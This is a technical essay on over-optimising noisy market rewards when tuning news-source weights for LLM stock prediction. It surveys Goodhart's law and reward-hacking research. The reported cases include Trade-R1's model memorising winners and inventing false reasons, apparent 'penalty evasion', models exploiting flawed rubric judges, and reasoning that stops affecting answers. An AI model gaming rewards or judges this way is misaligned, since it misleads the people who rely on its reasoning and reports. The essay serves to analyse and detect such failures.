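The accuracy figures don't support that interpretation. The two excluded outlets had supplied about a quarter of the retrieval collection, yet removing them and reordering the rest changed the number of correct answers by only about nine. If two very different sets of weights perform almost equally well, the test provides too little information to determine which outlets are better. PPO may have produced one of many weightings that would have scored about the same.

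The 2026 study can't settle the question either, because Zhao and Welsch don't publish the learned utilities for news and filings. A builder who wants a ranking can tune the weights separately on two periods and compare them. An outlet that gains weight in one period and loses it in the other has no stable place in the ranking, even if the final weights look conclusive.

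## Over-optimisation: what pushing harder on a noisy reward buys

An outlet's record is how often the model's answers matched the stock return when that outlet supplied the context. Chance affects this count, so the outlet with the best record after tuning has usually been lucky as well as useful. Builders who give it more weight therefore gain less than they would expect from its record. Optimising harder may also do damage, depending on what besides chance makes the record differ from the target.

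### Why the best-looking outlet disappoints

Suppose that

measured accuracy = true accuracy + noise

where the noise averages zero and is independent of the true accuracy. If both follow normal distributions, an outlet's advantage over the average outlet shrinks as follows:

expected true advantage = reliability × measured advantage

reliability = variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + variance of noise)

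*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the same formula for the rewards used to train chatbots. It describes the formula as dividing optimisation effort between the target and the noise in proportion to their variances.

For example, eight outlets might have true accuracies with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If predictions are right about half the time, the noise in accuracy measured over n predictions has a standard deviation of √(0.25 / n), or 2.24 points for 500 predictions. The measured accuracies then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2.24²) = 2.45 points. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking outlet appears 3.5 points above average. The reliability, or the share of the measured variance that comes from true differences, is 1 / (1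 + 5) = 0.17, so the outlet's true advantage is on average only about 0.6 points.

| Predictions per outlet | Reliability | Apparent advantage of the best-looking outlet | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.17 | 3.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 20,000 | 0.89 | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

More data leads to the selection of a better outlet but makes its measured advantage smaller. If the leading outlet's advantage falls from 3.5 points to 1.5 as results accumulate, that doesn't necessarily mean the outlet has declined.

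Searching through more candidates has a different effect. If the builder compares 100 outlets instead of eight, with 500 predictions each, the winner appears 6.1 points above average but is truly only 1.0 above. Compared with searching eight outlets, the apparent gain is 2.6 points higher and the true gain 0.4 points higher. When the candidates' scores are equally reliable and their noise is independent, searching more of them never hurts, but most of the extra reward is noise.

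Optimising harder can hurt if the accuracy estimates for the extra candidates are less reliable. Suppose a policy divides the market into ten equally common states and picks an outlet for each, although each outlet's true accuracy is the same in all ten. Each outlet's 20,000 predictions are then split into 2,000 per state. In each state, the chosen outlet appears 2.1 points more accurate than average but is really 0.9 points more accurate. A single outlet chosen for all states would appear 1.5 points more accurate and really be 1.3 points more accurate. The more flexible policy therefore earns more reward on the headlines used for tuning but does worse on new ones. Any policy network that uses returns and technical indicators to set the weights runs this risk.

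### An error that more data does not remove

So far, chance has been the only source of error. Now suppose that one of the eight outlets mostly repeats the previous day's price move. Its true accuracy is exactly average, but the market trended during the tuning period, so its measured accuracy is 3 points too high. The true accuracies of the other seven vary as before.

| Predictions per outlet | How often the echoing outlet looks best | True advantage of the best-looking outlet |
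|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46% | 0.36 points |
| 20,000 | 98% | 0.07 points |
| Unlimited | 99% | 0.03 points |

With 500 predictions, luck sometimes puts a better outlet ahead of the echoing one, but with 20,000 it rarely does, so the builder picks the echoing outlet almost every time. More data makes the choice worse on average because it reduces the noise without correcting the systematic error.

The damage is greater if the error is largest for the least useful outlets. That is plausible here, since an outlet that spends its time explaining price moves may do little reporting of its own. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the usual assumption that the error is independent of the goal. For a normally distributed goal and error, the share of a high measured score that reflects the goal is

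(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. When the goal varies more than the error, which is the case they analyse, this share is always positive and harder selection keeps improving the goal.

Market rewards may well fall outside that case. Suppose true usefulness has a standard deviation of 1 point, the systematic error has a standard deviation of 2 points, and their correlation is −0.6. Then a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.2, and the share is −0.2 / 2.6 = −0.08. The best-looking of eight outlets appears to be 2.3 points above average but is actually about 0.2 points below it. In general, the share is negative when the correlation is below −(standard deviation of the goal / standard deviation of the error), which is −0.5 here. No amount of extra data changes this, and neither does a milder reward, because the example doesn't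 depend on extreme values.

Validation on later returns exposes this error only if the trend ends and the echoing outlet loses its advantage, because returns from a continuing trend contain the same error. The only check that works in both cases is to measure the target itself, for example with human labels when the target is sentiment.

### The kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, name four ways optimising a measure can break its link to the goal. Two of them require only selection. In one, regressional Goodhart, selecting for the measure also selects for noise, as when a builder picks the outlet with the best record. They write that this effect "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat and advises "just use Bayes". The two statements are compatible, because the builder can use a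 statistical correction to estimate how much of an outlet's apparent advantage is real, but can't recover the advantage lost by choosing on noisy records.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into conditions unlike those in which the link between measure and goal was observed. For source weights, the observed conditions are prompts that mix several outlets. If tuning moves nearly all the weight to one outlet, the prompt contains five articles that share a house style and perhaps an original source. Together, they may be much less useful than the outlet's record in mixed prompts implies. A builder can test for this by scoring single-outlet prompts before letting the weights become that concentrated.

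Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the link between the measure and the goal, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people act on their knowledge of the measure. Tuning the source weights can't cause either one unless outlets or traders respond to those weights.

The previous day's price move influences both the echoing outlet's article and, in a trending market, the next return. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored shared cause. They would class it as worsening regressional or extremal effects, not as a causal problem, because nobody has intervened on anything. In their simple model, the measure and the goal are uncorrelated once the shared cause is held fixed. Echoing could therefore be tested by comparing outlets only on days that followed similar price moves. An outlet that merely repeats the move should then lose its lead.

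### Can a reward be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if raising it can lower the target, which means that the proxy and the target rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose one set of source weights scores 81% on human sentiment labels and 46% on next-day returns, and another scores 80% and 47%. Moving from the first set to the second raises the reward and lowers the target, so the return is a hackable proxy for sentiment.

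Their main theorem is that if the available policies include every small variation around some policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the target does and those that rate them all equal. The same holds if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward. For a finite set of policies, however, they prove that an unhackable proxy of neither kind always exists.

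Source weights vary continuously, but they affect the answers only by reordering documents. For a fixed list of past headlines and a model that always answers the same prompt in the same way, there are therefore finitely many possible sets of answers. This means that an unhackable proxy exists if the program doesn't choose between sets of weights at random, though nothing guarantees that the stock return is one. If the program can choose at random, as PPO does during training, every mixture of the sets is available, and a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the mixtures exactly as the target does.

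Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition of a hackable reward is strict, because it counts reversals that an optimiser might never meet. A reward can therefore be hackable without having been hacked. A more practical test is to take the ten or twenty sets of weights that tuning actually passed through, score each on returns and on human labels, and look for pairs that the two scores rank in opposite orders by more than the measurement error. Frequent reversals among the sets with the highest reward are a sign to stop tuning.

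### What happened with learned reward models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from chatbot training. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer, then optimised a chatbot against the proxies. They did this either with best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, or with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

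They tracked how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: reward = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α / 2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, while the proxy reward continues to climb. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

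Independent normal noise can't produce the fall after the peak, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers tend to be better among ordinary ones, a proxy might learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Training the proxy on more data reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

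Later work has confirmed the curve and filled in the role of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

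√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Extra freedom is useful only if the data can support it, so K should grow with the logarithm of the data. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Without label noise, the predicted dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward and clearly fitted better than growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for the square root in the prediction is weaker, since for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

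#### How much of this applies to source weights?

Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimisation to choosing among independent normal variables using noisy feedback, which is the same problem as choosing among the eight outlets. Their upper limit on the gain therefore also applies to a program that picks one outlet per headline according to the weights. The limit is σ × √(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the true values and K is the divergence. Moving from equal weights to a single outlet gives a divergence of log 8 = 2.08, so the gain can't exceed 2.04 points when σ is one point. The exact gain with perfect knowledge of the true values was 1.42 points.

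A divergence of 2.08 is also the most that any choice among eight equally weighted outlets can reach on one headline, whereas Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment reached about 10. A policy that only sets eight weights can't optimise a reward as hard as a chatbot that can write anything. The limit applies to each headline separately, however, so a policy network can still fit chance patterns across thousands of them.

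The rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves is less directly relevant here. Their proxies estimated the reward of answers unlike any in their training data, and the estimates got worse as the chatbot's answers moved further from that data. Historical returns require no such estimate, because each past headline has only three possible answers and the reward for each is known. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* would class this as a rule-based or verifiable reward, like checking the answer to a sum, rather than a learned one. But a verifiable reward can still be a poor measure of the target, and a finite history leaves room for overfitting. Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on the available sample and the target includes performance on new data.

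A more detailed reward may also be noisier. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) reports that scoring each step of a model's reasoning can lead to severe reward hacking during reinforcement learning, apparently because the step scores are noisy, and that scoring only the outcome sometimes works better. Replacing one shared reward with a separate score for each outlet would probably bring the same trade-off between detail and noise.

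### Heavy tails and a bounded reward

Chatbot developers usually keep the model close to its starting point by subtracting a KL-divergence penalty from the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail completely when the error in the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

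The argument rests on a policy that behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward. Suppose the starting policy earns a reward of 1,000 once in a million answers. Raising that frequency to once in a thousand adds about 1 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.006. If the rewards have heavier tails, the average can grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero. The target does not improve if these extreme rewards are errors. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, relaxing the KL penalty lets the target rise as far as one likes.

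El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi later constructed a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is small. In this case, pushing the measure to its limit drives the goal to its minimum.

Stock returns are heavy-tailed, so a reward equal to the raw return is exposed to this problem. *Trade-R1* models the noise in its market reward as normal, which leaves out the extremes. Most source-weighting rules avoid the problem by scoring answers as +1 or −1. Raising an event's probability by 0.001 can then change the average reward by at most 0.002, however large the price move. The proof of catastrophic failure doesn't apply to such a reward. This holds even with the class weights in Zhao and Welsch's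 source memory, because the largest is below 2.

Bounding the reward has a drawback, which Kwa and colleagues illustrate with a stock-trading program. If the designer clips the program's profits and losses to a fixed range, any gain or loss beyond that range no longer affects the reward. Rewarding only correct answers has a similar flaw, since the more accurate Bitcoin model in Jang and colleagues' work was less profitable. For a builder who wants profit, bounding the reward therefore replaces a problem of rare extremes with a systematic error. Clipping mostly helps a builder who wants sentiment labels, because with raw returns MongoDB's fall of 13.6% would have counted as much as 27 moves of 0.5%.

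Light tails don't guarantee protection from over-optimisation either. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed rewards in the two open reward models they tested, yet over-optimisation occurs in chatbots. They suspect this is because the errors depend on the target. In one of their counterexamples, only mediocre options have any error, so they get all the highest scores. Source weights could have the same problem if the mediocre outlets also made the fewest predictions, since their records would then be the noisiest.

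### Stopping early

Early stopping ends the tuning before the weights maximise the reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

Whether to stop the direct rule early depends on whether the headlines are new. If two outlets' accuracies differ by one percentage point, the expected gap between their weights after 500 predictions each is 0.001 before renormalising, with a standard deviation of 0.003 from chance. After 20,000 predictions each, the expected gap is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.02. New headlines therefore make the gap more reliable, and stopping early would waste information. A second pass over the same 20,000 headlines doubles both figures, to 0.08 and 0.04, so the weights become more extreme without any new evidence.

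To decide when to stop tuning, a builder can measure accuracy on later returns, which will show when the weights have begun to fit noise. This won't reveal a systematic error that the later returns share, so it is enough only if noise is the main problem. The builder could also detect a large loss of sentiment accuracy by testing on a few hundred human-labelled headlines kept out of the tuning.

### Shrinking the records

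Shrinkage multiplies each measured advantage by its reliability. In the example with 500 predictions, it would reduce the measured advantage from 3.5 points to 0.6. Aouad and colleagues' proof contains a general version of this result. If the proxy is the expected true reward given all the data, its average equals the average true reward under any policy chosen using those data, so the builder is not disappointed on average, however hard the program optimises.

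Shrinkage reduces how far the weights should move, but it can change the order of the outlets only when they have different numbers of predictions. For example, an outlet that is 3 points above average after 500 predictions has an expected true advantage of 0.5 points. One that is 1.2 points above average after 20,000 predictions has an expected true advantage of 1.1 points, so it should get more weight.

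It is hard to know how much the outlets' true accuracies differ. With n predictions per outlet, the reliability is n / (n + k), where k is 0.25 divided by the variance of the true accuracies. If their standard deviation is one percentage point, k is 2,500. The source memory of Zhao and Welsch sets k to 30, which would suit sources whose accuracies have a standard deviation of about nine points. A builder can estimate the true variance by subtracting the expected noise variance from the observed variance, but the estimate is very rough with only eight outlets. In the example with 500 predictions, the observed variance would average 6 squared percentage points and the noise variance 5, leaving 1, with a standard error of about 3.2.

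Shrinkage also assumes independent noise and no systematic error. After 20,000 predictions, it would reduce the echoing outlet's false advantage only from 3 points to 2.7.

### Limiting how far the weights move

Limiting how far the weights can move keeps them near a starting point that the builder trusts. PPO's clipping restricts the distance from a recent policy, not from that starting point. Gao and colleagues observed that clipping still slowed the drift from the initial policy and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on that drift, though they couldn't explain why.

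*Correlated Proxies* gives the clearest theory of when such a limit works. It defines a reasonable proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward below the base policy's. In one of its simulations, average speed is a proxy for short commutes. A program optimising average speed learned to block the on-ramps with self-driving cars, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

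The paper proves that

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Here r is the correlation and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large departures from the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. In its chatbot experiment, the base policy had a true reward of 16.4. Optimising the proxy without a limit reduced this to 9.2, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and a chi-squared penalty to 16.9. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has since adopted the same definition and proved that its own method of correcting a reward rules out hacking under certain conditions.

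The bound is useless for source weights when applied to single headlines. A reward of +1 or −1 has a standard deviation of about 1, while a spread of one percentage point in accuracy between outlets is only 0.02 on the same scale. A fixed set of weights could then guarantee a gain only if r were above 0.9998.

The bound is useful here if r is the correlation between the outlets' average measured and average true accuracies. Suppose the base policy weights all outlets equally, and the program picks one outlet per headline at random according to the weights. Putting all the weight on one outlet then gives a χ² of 7. If that outlet's measured accuracy is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, the bound guarantees a true gain only when r is above about 0.84. In the example without systematic error, r is typically about 0.41 with 500 predictions and 0.94 with 20,000, so only the larger sample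 would justify putting all the weight on that outlet.

Suppose the builder makes a smaller change, adjusting each weight in proportion to the outlet's measured advantage. The true gain is then exactly r times the proxy gain, with both measured in standard deviations, so a positive r is enough for a true gain. The direct rule makes this kind of change if it uses all outlets equally often. Hedge does not, because it puts almost all the weight on the leading outlet.

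In the example with the echoing outlet, moving all the weight to the best-looking outlet gained 0.03 points with unlimited data. A proportional change that raises the echoing outlet's weight from 0.125 to about 0.20 would gain roughly 0.17 points, because the other weights still move towards the more useful outlets. Proportional changes fail only if r is negative, as in the example where the least useful outlets had the largest errors. With eight outlets, an estimate of r has a standard error of nearly 0.4 when the true value is near zero, so a builder can't rule out a negative r from the outlets' averages alone.

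The limit also should not loosen automatically as results accumulate. Aouad and colleagues advise allowing more divergence with more data, but they assume that the feedback comes from the true reward, perhaps with random mistakes. If the return also contains a systematic error, a longer history justifies more confidence in the outlets' measured records, but not in how useful the outlets are.

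## When the reward is earned without using the evidence

A model that ignores the news and picks a stock that happens to rise earns the same reward as one that reads the news carefully and draws the right conclusion, because the reward depends on the stock's return and not on how the model chose it. *Trade-R1*, published in January 2026, measured how much training on returns weakened the connection between a model's choices and its evidence.

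### A model trained on returns alone

The Trade-R1 team trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a daily market briefing of about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with news, price trends and expert comments. The prompt also assigned one of 15 investment styles, such as "dividend detective" or "turnaround specialist". The model wrote its reasoning and then picked stocks. Its reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten trading days, minus the index's return and trading costs.

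The model was trained on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025. It was tested from July to October 2025 on Chinese shares and on US shares, which were not in the training data. A second language model, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for agreement among the evidence, the reasoning and the decision. The results are averages over five random seeds.

| Version | Return, China | Agreement, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Agreement, US |
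|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.6% | 0.897 | 0.019 | 16.9% | 0.774 |
| Market reward only | 37.6% | 0.437 | 0.225 | 12.6% | 0.659 |
| Fixed bonus for agreement | 39.4% | 0.956 | 0.004 | 11.4% | 0.758 |
| Bonus scaled by return | 37.8% | 0.974 | 0.001 | 15.3% | 0.777 |

With the market reward alone, the Chinese return rose by 5 percentage points, but the agreement score halved and the hallucination rate rose twelvefold. In the US, the return fell. The team concluded that the model had become a "momentum machine" that had memorized the past year's winning stocks and generated false reasons for buying them. This would explain the difference between the two countries, because memorizing Chinese winners doesn't help in choosing American shares.

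The team did not test this explanation directly. They could have counted how many of the chosen stocks had risen during training, or how many never appeared in the briefing. The judge receives only passages that mention the chosen stocks, so it would have no evidence for a stock missing from the briefing and would probably give a low score.

The reasoning may also have deteriorated without much effect on the choices. A reward based only on the outcome does not penalize unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), training rewarded a model for giving the right answer in the right format. Late in training, the model's output shrank to nine tokens, but its reward recovered to about its earlier level.

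In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by cutting a model's reasoning short and checking whether its answer changed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle-like tasks with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy generally improved, but on 19 tasks the answer came to depend less on the reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning hardly affected the answer after training, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

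Low agreement in Trade-R1 could mean that the model chose stocks without using the news, or that it used the news and explained itself badly. Changing the news and seeing whether the choices change would distinguish the two.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the return

The team's remedy was to include the judge's score in the reward. For each chosen stock, a program finds the passages that mention it and keeps those most similar to the model's answer. This shortens the judge's reading from about 30,000 tokens to 10,000. The judge then makes three checks:

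- whether the evidence supports the reasoning
- whether the decision follows from the reasoning
- whether the evidence supports the decision

The agreement score s is the average of the three. One example output in the paper shows why a single factual check isn't enough. The task was to find distressed companies with new managers. The model's reasoning included the correct fact that earnings per share at the food importer G. Willi-Food had risen 570%, but it treated the rise as a possible sign of new management, although the briefing contained nothing about new management.

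An obvious way to combine the score with the excess return r is to multiply them. This works for gains, but on a losing trade a lower score makes the penalty smaller. The team compared this with two other formulas:

fixed bonus: reward = r + 2s

scaled bonus: reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r > 0, and r × (2 − s) otherwise

The table shows what each formula pays, assuming that r is in percentage points.

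| Excess return and score | r × s | Fixed bonus | Scaled bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5%, s = 1.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| +5%, s = 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| −5%, s = 1.0 | −5.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 |
| −5%, s = 0.2 | −1.0 | −4.6 | −9.0 |

For a 5% loss, poor reasoning cuts the penalty from 5 to 1 under simple multiplication but raises it from 5 to 9 under the scaled bonus. Both lines of the scaled bonus formula equal 1.25r + |r| × (s − 0.75), so better agreement always raises the reward, by an amount proportional to the size of the return.

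If a builder enters a 5% return as 0.05 rather than 5, the fixed bonus of up to 2 will outweigh any realistic return, and the model will learn mainly to earn the judge's bonus. *Janus-Q* (2026), which also trains a trading model, argues against adding reward terms together because they can offset each other. It instead uses higher-level checks to control whether the lower-level rewards count.

The model trained with simple multiplication had an agreement score of 0.711 on winning trades and 0.578 on losing ones. With the scaled bonus, the score on losing trades was 0.966. The team calls the first result penalty evasion, meaning that the model learned to lower its score when it lost money.

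That explanation assumes the model can partly predict which trades will lose. The return isn't available when the model writes its answer, so it couldn't otherwise lower its score selectively. The gap could also arise because trades with weak evidence lose more often. In either case, simple multiplication is a poor choice, because it gives the model almost no average incentive to reason well if the average excess return is close to zero. This may be why even the score on winning trades was below the untrained model's 0.897.

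The team also claims to prove that the scaled bonus reduces the effect of market noise. The proof covers only winning trades, where a score of zero halves the reward, but the same score doubles the penalty on losing trades. If excess returns are normally distributed around zero, the variance of the reward at a score of zero is about 77% higher than with the market reward alone. Like FinSMART's, the training method then divides each group of eight rewards by its standard deviation, so halving every reward has no effect if all eight portfolios make money and have equally poor scores.

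### Can a model learn to please the judge?

Trade-R1 uses the judge's score as a reward and then reports it as a result. The rise from 0.897 to 0.974 therefore partly measures how well the model learned to produce what this judge scores highly. The fall to 0.437 is more convincing, because it comes from a model trained on returns alone, whose reward did not depend on the judge's score.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with one judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger judges from different companies scored the same answers but had no part in the training. With a weak training judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria newly credited by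 the training judge early in training and 65% by the end.

A stronger judge reduced the share of rejected credits to between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Many errors came from crediting a claim that the answer only implied. A judge with this weakness might accept the leap from higher earnings to new management.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report controlled experiments suggesting that the length of training affects whether a model exploits a flawed reward. They added a known flaw to the judge, such as a bonus for self-praise, and also tracked a clean score without the bonus. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the flaw, and the reward rose while the clean score fell or stalled. The exploitation appeared after 68 to 478 training steps, and it started sooner when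 the feature that earned the bonus was already common in good answers.

The Trade-R1 team stopped training at a preset step, before the model had converged, and acknowledged that longer training might teach it to get around the checks. A builder can watch for this by having a judge from another model family score a sample of answers throughout training. If the training judge's score rises while the other judge's does not, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. *Autorubric* (2026) made a similar comparison after training and found a smaller improvement under the independent judge. A builder can also test the training judge beforehand. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) had experts grade about 100 search queries and compared the judge's scores with theirs.

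Even an accurate agreement score wouldn't show that the evidence influenced the decision. A model could choose a stock from memory, find a favourable passage about it and write a consistent explanation. *Trading-R1* has the same limitation. It rewards quotations from the input in one stage of training and market outcomes in the next, but a model can quote a passage accurately without using it to decide.

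### Did better reasoning earn more?

The trading results give little support to the remedy. In the US, the model trained with the scaled bonus returned 15.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with 12.6% and 1.2 points for the model trained on the market reward alone. If these are standard deviations across the five seeds, the 2.7-point difference has a standard error of about 2.0 points. The untrained model returned 16.9%, more than either, so at most the remedy may have limited how much training lowered US returns.

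The seeds also share the same four months of prices. A test of about 85 trading days contains only eight separate ten-day periods, and by Lo's formula an annualised Sharpe ratio measured over four months has a standard error of about 1.7. In both countries, every version of the model had a lower Sharpe ratio than the index. Their higher returns in China came with peak-to-trough falls of between 10% and 12%, against 4% for the index.

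The agreement score also doesn't predict which model earns most. Among the larger models the team tested without training, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest US return, 21.3%, with the lowest agreement score, 0.471, and the highest hallucination rate, 0.371. The test was short, so this could be luck, but it does show that a model can have a high return without a high agreement score, or the reverse.

The Chinese return depended heavily on the choice of judge. The trained model earned 37.8% when the judge read selected passages, but only 26.5% when it read the full briefing, which was less than the model had earned before training. Because a poor judge may make the system worse, a builder who adds a judge should compare the trained model with the untrained one.

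### When training on returns improved forecasts

Guo and colleagues reported a more encouraging result. Their model searches prices, indicators and news available on a given date, then forecasts a stock's return. The training outcomes ended in December 2023, and the test began in May 2025. The reward depends on both the direction and the size of the forecast, and much of the smaller model's improvement came from the size of its forecasts.

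Several controls suggest that the model did more than learn a typical size. When the researchers shuffled the trained model's forecasts among stocks with the same forecast period, its score fell from 47.0 to 28.3. Its forecasts therefore contained information about the particular stock. The researchers also separated finding evidence from interpreting it, using the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Who found the evidence | Who made the forecast | Score |
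|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Untrained model | 23.1 |
| Trained model | Untrained model | 31.2 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 44.6 |

Better evidence raised the untrained model's score by 8.1 points, and better interpretation added 13.3. The 8.1-point gain helps in judging what source weights might achieve, since they also change the evidence without changing the reader. But the trained model could choose among 11 tools and run many searches, so adjusting eight weights would probably achieve less.

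Most of the useful evidence came from inputs other than news. Removing news lowered the trained model's score by only 2.7 points, to 44.3, still above the 42.0 scored by a simple trend-following rule. The model may have learned mainly to use prices and market conditions. That is legitimate if the goal is a forecast, but it wouldn't justify giving an outlet more weight.

Two features of this training may explain why it worked better than Trade-R1's. The researchers first taught the model with 3,631 worked examples, after removing those that used future information or made unreasonable forecasts. Without this step, reinforcement learning on returns raised the score only from 24.0 to 25.3. They also trained on cases where the evidence available at the time supported what later happened, which removes many lucky outcomes that a market reward would otherwise reinforce.

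The same screening makes the main test easier than real forecasting. When the test covered every candidate case from the latest period, the smaller model fell behind the price trend, but a larger one with 30 billion parameters beat the trend by 35.2 to 28.3. Training on market outcomes can therefore improve forecasts, but the strongest evidence comes from one model on one four-month set of decisions.

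A source-weighting system could use the same screening, updating its weights only when the retrieved documents contain something that could plausibly have moved the stock. The test should still include every headline. None of the source-weighting studies has tried this.

### Using the news without gaining from it

Replacing the news is a more direct test than asking a judge. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had two language models trade US shares in three different years, first with normal headlines, then with none, and finally with headlines about the wrong company. The agents had not been trained on market rewards, so this experiment tests the value of the news, not the effect of the reward.

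Without headlines, the agents' return over each period changed by an average of −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). With another company's headlines, it changed by −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1). The experiment found no clear benefit from the news, though a moderate one is still possible.

The agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, and across the wider study, all five models that traded actively were more likely to buy stocks with positive news. But the news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the next five days' returns relative to the market. A test of evidence use should therefore record both the answers and the reward. If changing the documents changes neither, the model is ignoring them, but if it changes only the answers, the model is using evidence that doesn't help.

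### What source weights alone could exploit

Tuning the source weights does not change the model, but the tuning can still earn reward by favouring outlets whose articles shift the model's answer in a profitable direction for reasons unrelated to their reporting. The three ways this could happen, described below, are inferred from how the loop works. No published study has measured how much any of them contributes to the learned weights.

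#### Repeating recent price moves

An outlet that repeats yesterday's price moves, like the one in the earlier examples, gives the model price information in the form of news. To test for this, a builder could replace the outlet's articles with one sentence stating the stock's recent return. If the model's answers are right just as often, the articles add nothing beyond the price.

The Indian study is weak evidence of this. When Chaithra and colleagues added recent prices to the prompt, the spread in accuracy between their four retrieval versions shrank from 1.5 percentage points to 0.4. This could mean the outlets had partly been supplying price information, but the model also answered "neutral" more often, which could have narrowed the spread by itself.

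#### Pulling answers towards neutral

Dry or heavily qualified articles may make the model answer "neutral" more often. Given the outcomes in Zhao and Welsch's 2026 test, an uninformed "neutral" is right 64.8% of the time and an uninformed "positive" or "negative" about 17.6%. An outlet whose articles switch 5% of answers at random from an uninformed "positive" or "negative" to "neutral" would therefore raise accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points.

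If the model answers "positive" or "negative" for 40% of headlines, and an outlet that provides real information raises the accuracy of those answers from 18% to 20%, overall accuracy rises by only 0.8 points. Under the direct rule, the dry outlet would gain three times as much extra weight as this outlet over the same number of headlines.

A higher share of "neutral" answers when the outlet is in the prompt would be a sign that the model is earning the reward without using the evidence. One possible remedy is to score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then subtract the usual frequency of the predicted label. A correct "neutral" would then earn 0.352 and a wrong one −0.648, while a correct "positive" would earn 0.822 and a wrong one −0.178. Answers given without information would earn zero on average, so changing answers to "neutral" at random would no longer raise the average reward.

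#### Covering a rising sector

A technology outlet that is usually positive will look accurate while technology shares are beating the market. Suppose the sector beats the market by 20% over a year, or about 0.08% a day, and a stock's residual return has a daily standard deviation of 1.3%. If returns within one standard deviation of zero count as neutral, the chance that "positive" is correct rises from 15.9% to 17.4%, even if the articles contain nothing useful about individual companies.

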